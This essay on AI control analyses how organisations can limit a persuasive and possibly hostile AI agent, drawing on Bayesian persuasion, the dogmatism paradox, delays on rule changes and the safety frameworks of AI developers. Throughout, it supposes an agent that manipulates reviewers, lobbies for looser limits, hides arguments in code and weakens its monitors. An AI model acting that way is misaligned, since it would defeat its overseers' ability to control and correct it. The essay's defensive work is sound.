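Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Security Priorities* that having one AI agent review another's action provides a weaker guarantee than having one person review another's. Agents trained on similar data probably share blind spots, and the same misleading input may fool both. This conclusion is expert judgement, not a measurement, and some of the experts work for companies that sell AI security services. But the reasoning seems sound, and it applies most strongly to two copies of the same model.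 Gekker and colleagues recommend human review, limits built into hardware, or mathematical proof instead.

### Separating the listeners from the powers

In the story of Ulysses, the sailors steering the ship also had wax in their ears and orders to tie him tighter if he begged to be freed, so the only person who could hear the song couldn't steer.

Companies have long divided work in a similar way. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, traces separation of duties to accounting, where no single person may both propose a sensitive transaction and approve it. *ContextNest* (2026) describes software that enforces this division for the documents AI agents may read, so even a senior reviewer can't publish a version they wrote. The check runs on the server, so reviewers can't bypass it by altering the program on their own computers.

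The traditional division of work relies on two employees rarely agreeing to steal together, but a persuasive agent can get both to cooperate without either knowing that anything is wrong. Jing also cites a warning that AI agents can approve their own requests by passing them through one another. The company should therefore divide the work by who hears the agent, as well as by who proposes and who approves.

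| Role | Hears the agent? | What the role can do |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Yes | Question the agent and submit a request in fixed fields |
| Checker | No | Contact the supplier and record whether the order is genuine |
| Director | No | Approve or refuse the payment |
| Payment service | Receives only fixed fields | Pay if the check and the approval are both present |

The buyer can explore the agent's ideas freely, because even a buyer who believes everything the agent says can only submit a bad request. The agent may persuade the supplier to confirm a false order, so the checker also needs records that neither the agent nor the buyer can write. Accountants traditionally match the invoice against the purchase order and a delivery record, and verify any change of bank details separately.

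The weak point is ordinary conversation, because no software can stop the buyer from catching the director in the corridor and explaining why this order is different. A large company can give the approval power to someone in another city who doesn't know the buyers. In a firm of four people, everyone can easily talk to everyone else, so the owner may have to pay an outside accountant to hold that power, or keep the payment limit low enough that the firm can bear the loss.

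Honest arguments don't reach the director either. If a machine breaks down and the agent finds a replacement that really must be ordered today, the buyer can't tell the director why the order is urgent, and the director refuses it.

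## Is it reasonable to refuse an argument that one cannot answer?

Suppose a reviewer hears an agent's reasons, finds nothing wrong with them and still says no. Whether that refusal is unreasonable depends largely on how often the agent could have made an equally good case for something false. Most people would call the reviewer dogmatic, and the refusal looks worse than the director's mistake in refusing the urgently needed replacement machine, because the director never heard the case for it.

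### How much does a convincing case prove?

Suppose a reviewer hears 1,000 claims that the company must pay some unknown supplier at once, and 100 of them are true. The speaker can argue convincingly for 90% of the true claims and 9% of the false ones, so the reviewer finds 90 true claims and 81 false ones convincing. The chance that a convincing claim is true is 90 in 171, or about 53%.

Now suppose the speaker can argue convincingly for every claim. All 1,000 sound convincing, but still only 100 are true, so the chance that a claim is true stays at 10% after the reviewer hears the argument for it.

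If $c_T$ is the share of true claims that the speaker can argue for convincingly, and $c_F$ the share of false ones, then

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{c_T}{c_F}$$

So a speaker's arguments become less informative as the speaker gets better at defending false claims. If this speaker could argue convincingly for 30% of false claims instead of 9%, a convincing argument would raise the chance that the claim is true to only 25%.

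The calculation assumes that the speaker picks claims regardless of whether they are true. If the speaker takes up a share $s_T$ of the true claims and $s_F$ of the false ones, the ratio becomes $s_T c_T / (s_F c_F)$. An honest agent that can argue for anything might take up half of the true claims and, by mistake, 5% of the false ones. Its case raises the chance to 53% again, because the agent has already filtered out most of the false claims. A hostile agent might take up 20% of the true claims and 80% of the false ones, and its case would lower the chance to about 3%. A reviewer who can't tell which agent is speaking can't assume that 10% is right.

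The formula also covers only how convincing the case sounds. A fact the agent mentions may still be evidence if the reviewer can check it elsewhere, although the agent chose which facts to mention.

### Learning not to follow arguments

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander describes reaching a similar view by reading fringe history. A book by Immanuel Velikovsky seemed obviously correct, then so did the rebuttals, and then so did the replies to them. Alexander stopped changing sides only after reading other fringe authors, who were almost as persuasive but contradicted one another. Most of them had to be wrong, so Alexander stopped trying to judge such arguments and accepted what professors of archaeology believe. Alexander concludes that if false arguments sound as good as true ones, "argument convincingness provides no evidence either way".

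Alexander refuses to be persuaded by such arguments only on unfamiliar subjects that attract deceptive ones. But for most people, Alexander considers taking ideas seriously the wrong strategy 99% of the time. When the essay first appeared, under the pen name Yvain, one reader pointed out that being unable to counter an argument is different from understanding it, so a careful person can wait until they understand. Another thought people should learn to tell good arguments from bad ones instead of giving up. Both suggestions are sensible when the listener reasons nearly as well as the speaker, but they help much less against an agent that can make people feel they have understood something false.

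It is harder to decide what to believe instead. Alexander notes that "astrology doesn't work" sounds weird in some circles, so people who stick to what they already believe also keep their mistakes. If a reviewer has talked to an agent for months, some of the reviewer's existing beliefs may have come from the agent. The 10% in the example should therefore come from a source the agent can't influence, such as the company's own records of how many urgent requests turned out to be genuine.

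### Kripke's dogmatism paradox

In 1972 the philosopher Saul Kripke presented an argument that seems to justify far more stubbornness than this. Borges (2015), in *On synchronic dogmatism*, illustrates it with a bicycle chained to a fence in the owner's backyard. In outline, the argument runs:

1. You know that the bicycle is in the yard.
2. Any evidence against a true statement is misleading, because it points to a false conclusion.
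3. You therefore know that any evidence against the bicycle's being there is misleading.
4. If you know that doing something will lead to a result you want above all to avoid, you should resolve now not to do it.
5. If you want above all to avoid false beliefs, you should therefore resolve now to ignore any such evidence.

This would mean ignoring a neighbour who sees no bicycle, and even police who phone to say they have found it on the edge of town. Borges calls these results ridiculous.

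Gilbert Harman replied that people can lose knowledge. Beddor's *The Toxin and the Dogmatist* gives a simple model. Suppose knowing something requires being at least 95% confident, and you are 96% confident about where the bicycle is. The neighbour's call lowers your confidence below 95%, so you no longer know where the bicycle is or that the evidence is misleading, and you have no excuse for ignoring that evidence.

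Kripke answered that he was talking about a resolution made beforehand, while you still know the claim is true. Yablo's *Review of Philosophical Troubles* (2013) compares this to "tying myself to the mast", although a resolution does not physically restrain you.

Beddor's solution distinguishes planning to hear the evidence and ignore it from planning to avoid hearing it at all. Beddor argues that the first plan is always irrational, because you can foresee that ignoring the evidence will be irrational, and it is irrational to intend what you know will be irrational. The second plan is usually irrational too because, as I. J. Good's 1967 theorem shows, looking at free evidence never lowers the expected value of your decision if you will interpret the evidence correctly and act on it sensibly.

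The theorem fails for people who know they will respond badly. Beddor gives the example of someone who gives too much weight to what the website BuzzFeed publishes, and so sensibly avoids reading it. Another of Beddor's examples, a traveller looking for a gate, can show the size of the effect. Suppose the traveller is 90% sure that the flight leaves from G30. Going to the right gate earns 10 points and going to the wrong one loses 10, so going straight to G30 is worth $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 10 = 8$ points on average. There are two possible gates, and a departures board shows the right one 80% of the time. A careful traveller would go to G30 whatever the board showed, and so would still average 8 points. A traveller who always obeys the board would average only $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 10 = 6$ points, and so does better not to look at it.

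A reviewer who expects an agent to be too persuasive is like the traveller who obeys the board. On Beddor's view, the reviewer can reasonably avoid the agent, but can't reasonably plan to listen and then disregard real evidence. Alexander's rule is compatible with this. If the agent can argue equally well for anything and picks its claims without regard to truth, its eloquence isn't evidence, and the reviewer is correct to give it no weight.

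*Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) defends Kripke's conclusion for people who really know something and care only about not losing a true belief. For example, an airport guard who knows that a passenger carries no weapon doesn't need to search them. The philosopher Michael Veber worries that people with a policy of dismissing misleading evidence would also dismiss evidence they wrongly think is misleading. The paper accepts that this risk is real but answers that the paradox concerns people who truly know. That is a fair answer about the paradox, but it doesn't help a reviewer, who can be wrong and still feel exactly as if they know.

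### Arguments with no visible flaw

In *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, Jeremy Fantl defends a more limited kind of closed-mindedness. He argues that you can study an argument at length, find it compelling, find no flaw in it, and still know that its conclusion is false. He also holds that lacking expertise can help you keep that knowledge.

Suppose someone who has never studied algebra reads a ten-line "proof" that 1 equals 2. The proof divides by zero, but this reader doesn't know enough to spot the error, so their failure to find one is almost no evidence that the proof is valid. They still know that 1 isn't 2. A mathematician who had searched just as hard and found no error would have more reason to take the proof seriously.

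Fantl concludes that people shouldn't listen with an open mind to arguments they know are misleading, because they shouldn't be willing to become less confident. He adds that sometimes they shouldn't engage at all, since arguing with a closed mind can be manipulative or pointless. McCormick (2024), in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, disagrees with the second point and argues that engaging with a closed mind can be fruitful. That seems right for a reviewer who tells the agent that nothing it writes will change the decision, because the agent might still supply a document worth checking.

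Fantl's defence works best for things that people know very well, such as that 1 is not 2. A reviewer rarely knows that an invoice is false, but can refuse payment without settling that question. The reviewer can consistently say "You may well be right, and I still won't pay" if there is a good reason to follow a rule. Economists have studied when such a rule leads to better decisions.

### A prosecutor who never lies

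Better reasoning doesn't fully protect a listener when the speaker controls which evidence exists. Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* describes a prosecutor and a perfectly rational judge who both initially think there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers a wrongful conviction exactly as bad as a wrongful acquittal. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate, for example which forensic tests to order, and must report the result truthfully. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works.

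With no investigation, the judge always acquits. With one that reveals the truth, the judge convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor can do better with a test that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and does so 3 times in 7 when the defendant is innocent. Of 100 defendants, the test then incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The chance that an incriminated defendant is guilty is

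$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7 \times \tfrac{3}{7}} = \frac{0.3}{0.6} = 50\%$$

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the judge convicts when guilt and innocence are equally likely, so the conviction rate is 60%. The judge makes no error in reasoning, and nobody lies.

Being rational keeps the judge from doing worse with the prosecutor's evidence than without it, but the evidence doesn't help either. By always acquitting, the judge would be right about 70 defendants in 100. With the prosecutor's test, the judge convicts 30 guilty and 30 innocent people, correctly acquits the other 40, and is again right about 70.

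The judge would do better by announcing a stricter standard before the investigation. Suppose the judge will convict only if the chance of guilt is at least 90%. The prosecutor's old test would no longer lead to a conviction, and the prosecutor's best replacement would incriminate only one in 21 innocent defendants.

| Chance of guilt that the judge requires | Convictions per 100 defendants | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
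|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| 75% | 40 | 10 | 90 |
| 90% | 33 | 3 | 97 |

The judge gets better evidence by promising to refuse cases that would otherwise be just convincing enough. An agent that chooses which suppliers to investigate and reports truthfully is in the prosecutor's position, and its reviewer could set a stricter standard in the same way. This helps only if the prosecutor or agent can produce stronger evidence. If no test could reach 90%, the judge would acquit all 30 guilty defendants and again be right 70 times.

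### Deciding in advance what will count

*On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) studies a listener who must decide whether to accept a speaker's request. The right decision depends on two facts. The speaker knows both, but the listener can check at most one. The listener fixes a rule in advance for which fact to check and when to accept, knowing that the speaker will say whatever makes acceptance most likely.

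For example, an agent might recommend a supplier. The supplier has one score for price and one for quality, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and is worth using if the scores add up to at least 1. A listener who checks only the price score and accepts at 0.5 or more will be wrong a quarter of the time.

The listener could instead let the agent choose which score to reveal, and then check it. The agent will always reveal the higher one. If the listener accepts when that score is at least $t$, where $t$ is 0.5 or more, the share of wrong decisions is

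$$(1-t)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(2t-1)^2$$

The first term counts bad suppliers that the listener accepts, and the second counts good ones that the listener refuses. A threshold of 0.5 still gives an error rate of 25%, all from bad suppliers that the listener accepts. The best threshold is 2/3, which gives an error rate of 16.7%.

Under this rule, the listener sometimes refuses a request that looks good. Suppose the agent reveals a score of 0.6, so the other score must be at least 0.4. Because the agent revealed the higher score, the other lies between 0 and 0.6, and the chance that it reaches 0.4 is one in three, rather than the 60% it might seem. The listener should refuse, even though the revealed score is genuine and above average.

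The error rate already assumes that the agent makes the best choice it can, so a more eloquent agent can't raise it unless the listener breaks the rule. The listener only has to read one verified number and compare it with 2/3.

### Can a person keep to the plan?

Keeping to the rule is fairly easy in the supplier example, because a listener who remembers how the agent chose the score will see that 0.6 isn't good enough. It is harder for the judge with the 90% standard. Suppose the prosecutor bets that the judge will give in, and brings a case that makes guilt 60% likely. Convicting is more likely to be right than acquitting, but if the judge convicts, prosecutors will learn that they can win without meeting the standard.

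The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) discusses such problems, in which each choice seems to suit a person's concerns but the series of choices doesn't. The judge could respond in three ways. A myopic judge decides each case as it comes, and so convicts. A sophisticated judge foresees the temptation and gives up the power to convict below 90% in advance. A resolute judge keeps to the standard because it was the best plan. The philosopher Edward McClennen argued that resolute choice is rational because resolute people do better by their own standards than people who abandon their plans, and they don't need a device to bind them.

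The toxin puzzle, by the philosopher Gregory Kavka, is a well-known challenge to this view. As Beddor recounts it, a billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon that would make you painfully ill for a day. The billionaire pays in the morning, so by the afternoon you have no reason to drink and a good reason not to. Kavka concluded that you can't form the intention, because intentions depend on having reasons to act. Similarly, the prosecutor has already chosen the test by the time the judge sees the evidence, so an acquittal can't improve the test.

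A defender of resolute choice can answer that the plan itself gives the judge a reason to follow it, since only people who follow through get the benefit of such plans. Critics will say this assumes what it needs to prove. The dispute matters less when the judge expects more cases, because an acquittal now encourages prosecutors to bring better evidence in later cases. A reviewer who deals with the same agent every week also has this kind of reason to follow through.

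But an agent can attack the resolution itself by arguing that the people who wrote the rule never imagined this case, or that nobody will ever learn of the exception. Sometimes that will be true, and a sensible person would want to make the exception. Resolute choice helps explain why keeping to a rule can be reasonable, but a worst-case reviewer has no resolve. The guarantee still has to come from devices that enforce the refusal.

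### What if the warning is true?

One drawback of these rules is that the refused argument may be right. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* quotes John Stuart Mill's argument that anyone who is sure a silenced opinion is false assumes their own infallibility. Alexander acknowledges this drawback too. People who take strange arguments seriously are more likely to become cranks or terrorists, but Alexander thinks only they can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong.

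A reviewer can act on a warning without believing it. Suppose an agent reports that a machine is about to catch fire, and 10% of such warnings are true. Stopping the machine costs €500, and a fire would cost €100,000. Stopping it avoids an expected loss of €10,000, so the reviewer should do so even if the agent's eloquence is no evidence that the warning is true.

An agent could exploit this by inventing larger and larger disasters. Alexander mentions Pascal's Mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for money and describes stakes so enormous that even a tiny chance they are real seems to justify paying. Alexander has never heard a coherent argument against this reasoning, or met anyone who follows it. To avoid the problem, the company could list minor precautions that staff may take on any warning, and limit how often they may take them. The list could include stopping a machine,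 but not paying an unknown firm.

For anything more expensive, the company can require evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's words. Suppose a smoke detector sounds in 99% of real fires and 1% of false alarms, and the agent can't tamper with it. A warning that was 10% likely to be true becomes 92% likely when the detector sounds:

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.99}{0.1 \times 0.99 + 0.9 \times 0.01} \approx 0.92$$

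The director could treat the broken machine the same way, by accepting a report from a maintenance engineer who has inspected it and hasn't heard from the agent. A true warning then reaches the director even if the agent expresses it badly.

Some true warnings come without evidence that anyone can check in time. An agent may correctly infer from dozens of small signs that a supplier will go bankrupt next week. The company can give the argument to an employee who has no power to pay and no contact with the director, and ask that employee to look for checkable evidence, such as a court filing. But the supplier may fail before the employee finds any.

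The rule is worth its cost only if the agent is likely enough to be hostile or hijacked. Suppose the company has two real emergencies a year, loses €20,000 on each because the director refuses to pay, and without the rule would lose all €300,000 in its account to a hostile agent. The rule then costs €40,000 a year and pays for itself only if the chance of such an attack is above about 13% a year. Many companies would consider that cost too high. If checkable evidence lets the director pay in most real emergencies and the yearly loss falls to €6,000, the rule is worth having when the chance of an attack is above 2% a year.

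## Who can change the rules, and what if that person is persuaded?

The company's €20,000 monthly limit holds however well the agent argues for an invoice, so an agent that wants more money would do better to argue for a higher limit. Persuading a reviewer to approve a bad €15,000 invoice costs the company that amount once, while persuading someone to raise the limit to €200,000 could cost it another €180,000 every month until its account is empty.

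Every control in the previous sections leaves somebody who can change its rules. People write the grants, certify the effect contracts, hold the signing keys and set the specifications. A change loosens a rule if it lets an agent do more, and tightens it if it lets the agent do less. A persuasive agent gains most from persuading people who can loosen a rule, because one success applies to every later case.

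### Reviewer, manager, board, owner

Suppose the reviewer can't change the limit but the finance manager can. The guarantee then holds only if the agent can't reach the manager. The company could reserve the decision for the board, but the owner can replace the board, so the guarantee would depend on the owner. Each step up leaves fewer people for the agent to persuade, but those people have wider powers. A persuaded manager can raise the limit, while a persuaded owner can also dismiss the manager or move the company's money to a bank that enforces no limit.

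The agent doesn't have to speak to any of them itself. It could send the buyer an accurate monthly report of the discounts missed and deliveries delayed because of the limit. The case against the limit would then reach the owner through trusted colleagues who sincerely believe it.

This regress ends only at a person the agent can't reach, or at something nobody can change quickly. Adding another supervisor can't end it, because somebody can overrule that supervisor too.

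### Slow loosening and immediate tightening

Let $G$ be the set of effects the agent may cause now and $G'$ the set that somebody proposes instead. The payment service can treat the two halves of the change differently:

$$\text{at once: } G \cap G' \qquad\qquad \text{after 30 days: } G'$$

If the manager replaces one supplier with another, the old supplier drops off the list immediately and the new one joins it a month later. A program can compare the old and new lists without judging whether the change is wise.

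Switching off a monitor, deleting a log or shortening the 30-day delay also lets the agent do more, even if it doesn't look like loosening a rule, so these changes must wait as well. Hungary's constitution shows what can happen when a safeguard isn't itself protected from repeal. It required four fifths of parliament to agree on the rules for drafting a new constitution, but two thirds could repeal that requirement. A party alliance that won two thirds of the seats in 2010 repealed it and adopted a new constitution the next year without the opposition's support. Sweden's parliament, by contrast, must pass a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between, and must follow the same procedure to change that requirement. The election gives voters a chance to stop the change, though it doesn't help if they agree with it.

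As with a persuaded reviewer, a delay alone only postpones the loss. Someone the agent can't reach must be able to refuse the change during the delay, and this protection is weaker if that person's silence counts as approval. Suppose an outside accountant can veto any loosening of the rules but overlooks 5% of the notices. An agent that persuades the manager to propose one loosening every month has a 46% chance of getting at least one through in a year ($1 - 0.95^{12}$). If each loosening instead needs the accountant's signature, the rules stay as they are when the accountant overlooks a notice.

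Blockchain projects have tested enforced delays with real money at stake, because their rules are programs that anyone can read and attack. Three cases went wrong in different ways.

- Beanstalk, a cryptocurrency project, let two thirds of its voters pass an emergency proposal after one day. In April 2022 an attacker borrowed enough cryptocurrency for a few seconds to hold that majority, and the project lost about $182 million. The attacker had published the proposals a day earlier, with one disguised as a donation to Ukraine, and nobody stopped them.
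- Compound, a lending service, had the opposite problem. A faulty update in September 2021 began paying out far too many tokens, and no one could switch the payments off, because every change had to go through a process of about seven days.
- Drift, a trading service, had removed its delay before thieves struck on 1 April 2026. QuillAudits' *Drift Protocol $285M Multisig Exploit (Explained)* (2026) describes how they deceived two of the five people who controlled the service into signing harmful transactions in advance. Two signatures were enough. The thieves later used them to take over and emptied the vaults in under 12 minutes.

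The security firm Halborn lists the missing delay and the two-signature rule among the factors that made the Drift theft easier. Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026) quotes the project's description of "a rapid takeover" of its Security Council's powers. A delay would have given the other three signers time to react, but the people in charge had been free to remove the existing one, and they did.

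The company can also cap the size of each increase. If the monthly limit can rise by at most 10% a month, a system that persuades someone to approve the maximum increase every month for a year would raise it from €20,000 to about €63,000.

An agent could exploit immediate tightening by persuading a clerk to cut the limit to zero. The company would need 30 days to restore it and might give up on the whole arrangement in the meantime. The clerk's cut could therefore expire after a week, restoring the old limit without a new decision. This is safe enough because the company had already approved the old limit through the slow process.

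### Distance, hardware and outside consent

Keeping rule-setters away from the agent is the simplest way to end the regress, but they need information about how their rules are working, and the agent may have produced that information. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) anticipates this problem at AI developers, where highly capable AI systems may do much of the research behind risk assessments, and recommends examining whether those systems have manipulated the key evidence. The purchasing company has an easier task because its bank and suppliers keep records that the agent can't write, whereas at an AI developer, almost every log and test result may come from software that an AI wrote.

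Hardware can fix some limits more firmly than software. The company could buy a signing device that approves at most twenty payments a month and can't be updated. Nobody could then be talked into changing a setting, and raising the limit would require replacing the device. But the owner could still tell the bank to accept a different device. Mistakes in hardware can also be hard to fix. Intel, for example, can't repair a flaw in its memory encryption with an update. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a tamper-proof hardware module for AI model weights eighth among the most important security priorities, so they regard it as something still to be developed.

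The last option is to require the consent of an outside body. Even a body the agent can't reach can decide badly if the people seeking its consent also supply its information. Boeing needed approval from the US aviation regulator for the 737 MAX. In a 2021 settlement, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the regulator about a flight-control program, and pilots' manuals then left the program out. It contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

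OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot in which four outside research organisations work inside the company to evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring, under rules for disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Their role is to evaluate, so to make them a binding check, OpenAI would also have to make some changes impossible without their signature.

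### Have AI developers' safety frameworks bound them?

Several AI developers publish safety frameworks, which name dangerous capabilities and the safeguards the company will have in place before its models reach them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the website of the research organisation GovAI. These frameworks are a good test of self-imposed rules, because the company that must obey them can also rewrite them. Companies made the changes below for ordinary business reasons, and there is no sign that an AI persuaded anyone to make them.

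| When | Developer | What changed | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | It may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | The frontier of AI may shift |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Its current security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and the main threats don't depend on theft |
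| February 2026 | Anthropic | It dropped its commitment to pause, and turned stricter future safeguards into recommendations for the industry | One company can't keep the world safe by stopping alone |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | An outside trust gained the power to approve external reviewers | Part of a general update |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | It must show full risk reports to at least 200 employees, instead of all regular-clearance staff | Some information is very sensitive, and the company is growing |
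| August 2026 | OpenAI | It began to rewrite its framework | Models were reaching the highest thresholds |

The change of February 2026 drew the most criticism. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic's original statement that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety measures fell behind. That commitment was weaker than it sounded because it had an exception. According to Williams and Freund, the exception first covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a catastrophe. In the second version, of October 2024, it applied if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the matter closely think the company broke its word.

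A company can also avoid a commitment by deciding that the conditions that trigger it haven't been met, so the people who make that decision have nearly as much power as the people who set the conditions. Anthropic's list of changes (2026) records a 10 February decision that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research. The company admitted that ruling this out required "more subjective" assessments than it would like, and it published a sabotage risk report anyway. Two weeks later, the new policy removed that threshold and kept only a higher one.

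Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees. The company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect. The procedure is the same whether a change loosens or tightens the policy, and it requires neither a waiting period nor the Trust's consent.

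Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. As conditions for using the 2025 clause about rivals, OpenAI promised to confirm that the risks had changed, announce any adjustment, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective. But OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions.

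The frameworks have still had real effects. Anthropic credits its policy with forcing it to build filters against biological and chemical weapons, which it activated in May 2025. OpenAI's framework slowed the company down in August 2026, when it suspected that its coming model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused two weeks of training and put its largest planned run on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating, which required stronger safeguards before release. Two days later, its *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's broad release with strengthened protections. The framework made OpenAI do extra work, but OpenAI itself decided when it had done enough, and it was rewriting the framework at the time.

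### The case for flexibility

The developers' main argument is about competition. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops and careless ones carry on, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research. In announcing the February rewrite, Anthropic (2026) adds that its thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Some of the stricter safeguards may also be impossible for one company. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that calls the highest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible".

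Fixed commitments can make a company less honest. Williams and Freund point out that if declaring a dangerous capability triggers a pause, a developer has a reason not to declare it. The new policy dismayed them at first, but they warmed to it because they think admitting a constraint is better than retaining a promise that no one will follow. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, describes a move away from "binding ourselves to the mast" in his personal defence of it, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026).

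These are good reasons for a company that knows little about the future. But a hostile agent could also use the competition argument to get a rule relaxed. If rivals really are close, it wouldn't need to lie, and an AI that helps its developer analyse rivals can choose which facts to mention. A developer could keep much of its flexibility by letting its own staff tighten rules but requiring a month's delay and an outside signature to loosen them. The delay would also hold up justified changes, which is a real drawback when competitors release new models every few weeks.

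### An override that an agent can argue for

Suppose a flood destroys the company's pumps, and replacements cost €60,000. The company may want an emergency button that lets the director lift the monthly limit. A worst-case director will press it whenever the agent describes a flood, so everything the button permits must be added to $R$, even if no flood ever happens.

Fear makes such powers easier to misuse. On 28 February 1933, the day after a fire gutted the German parliament building, President Hindenburg signed an emergency decree that suspended basic rights. Ministers had presented the fire as the start of a communist uprising. The decree stayed in force until the Nazi regime fell in 1945.

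Having no override can also be deadly. After the attacks of September 2001, airlines fitted cockpit doors that a person inside can keep locked even against crew members who know the emergency code, so a hijacker gains nothing by forcing the code out of a flight attendant. In March 2015, the same design allowed a Germanwings co-pilot to lock the captain out and fly the aircraft into a mountainside, killing all 150 people on board.

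Many designers compromise by limiting emergency powers to stopping what the agent is doing. A persuaded person can then interrupt useful work but can't give the agent new permissions.

| Design | What a persuaded person can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Many people can stop the agent, and restarting it takes the slow route | Halt useful work | One false alarm can cost days |
| The stop lapses after a fixed time | Halt work briefly, again and again | The agent may resume before anyone finds the fault |
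| The agent's permission expires unless somebody renews it | Keep renewing it, if the agent can reach the renewer | It protects only if the renewer is out of reach |
| Everything stops when the control system fails | Halt everything by breaking the control system | A single fault stops all work |
| The system returns to its last tested version | Undo recent improvements | The old version may have a known security hole |

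OpenAI has built a large example of the fourth design. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署"Control Room"控制系统* (2026) explains the mechanism. An AI monitor, or whoever else orders the stop, sends the job's identifier to Control Room. When the job next asks a model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it doesn't. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from stored copies of earlier permissions. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses every request.

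An agent therefore gains nothing by persuading an engineer to disable Control Room. It would do better to persuade someone to mark a stopped job as safe, so the power to restart needs more protection than the power to stop. Noticing the problem may also take much longer than stopping it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, but the Drift thieves needed less than 12.

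Stopping isn't always safe either. In 1972 a Japanese train caught fire in the Hokuriku Tunnel, and the crew stopped it there, as the rules required. Thirty people died, and the railway later told crews to drive a burning train out of a tunnel first. The designers of a hospital or power station would likewise have to choose a safe state in advance, and an agent could still try to persuade someone to trigger it at the worst moment. A stop also doesn't replace the pumps, so the company could arrange flood insurance or a standing contract with a pump supplier while nobody is frightened.

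### A research agent at an AI developer

The purchasing agent can lose its company money, but an agent that writes and deploys code at an AI developer could tamper with the systems that monitor it or with the training of the next model. The design below assumes that the coding agent may be hostile and can persuade every engineer it talks to. Release reviewers, rule-setters and an outside body that holds a signing key never hear from the agent or from those engineers.

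Suppose an engineer wants the agent to fix a fault that slows down training. The work goes through five steps:

1. A rule-setter signs a grant for the task. It lets the agent read the training code, edit a separate copy, use 500 hours of processor time and propose changes to two named folders.
2. The agent works in a sandbox. It can download software only from a fixed collection of approved packages, and it can't send anything outside.
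3. A program strips the comments from the proposed code, builds it, and runs tests and proof checks that the rule-setters wrote beforehand.
4. A release reviewer reads the stripped code and signs its hash.
5. The deployment service checks the signature and installs the code on 1% of the machines. It returns to the previous version if any of several fixed measurements leaves its permitted range.

The program removes comments because they can carry arguments, but variable names can carry them too. Replacing those names with neutral ones would prevent this but make the code much harder to review, so the company has to decide which risk is worse.

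| Power the agent might seek | Control | Trusted base | Human judgement that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading secret data | The grant names the files, and the sandbox blocks the rest | Sandbox, its administrators | Which files the task needs |
| Putting code into production | Machine checks and a signature on the exact code | Build system, checkers, release reviewers | Whether the code does something harmful that the checks miss |
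| More computing power | A fixed quota for each task and month | The scheduler and its administrators | How large the quota should be |
| Copying model weights | No grant allows it, and hardware caps outgoing data | Network hardware, data-centre staff | How low to set the cap |
| Contact with outsiders | No mail or open internet access from the sandbox | Network rules, whoever maintains the package collection | Which packages are safe |
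| Weakening its monitors | A 30-day delay and the outside body's signature | The rule system, the outside body | Whether the weaker rule is acceptable |
| Restarting after a stop | Signatures from two people who never hear from the agent | Stop system, the two signers | Whether somebody has fixed the cause |
| Shaping the next model | Only signed data and training instructions enter the run | Signing system, data team | Whether the training will produce the intended behaviour |

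The easiest way around the design is to persuade an engineer, who could type in the agent's code by hand and submit it as their own. Human code must therefore pass through the same gate. The company's leaders need similar limits. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate research, AI companies have controls that would stop even their chief executives from getting around internal usage rules.

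Parts of this design already exist. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes sandboxing models during research and closely monitoring them when the company uses them internally. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to require several people's authorisation for access to model weights, along with code review, temporary permissions and a hardware login device. It also planned to require a written justification and an employee's approval. These last two steps depend on someone judging a reason, so a persuasive agent could get past them unless it has no way to reach the approver.

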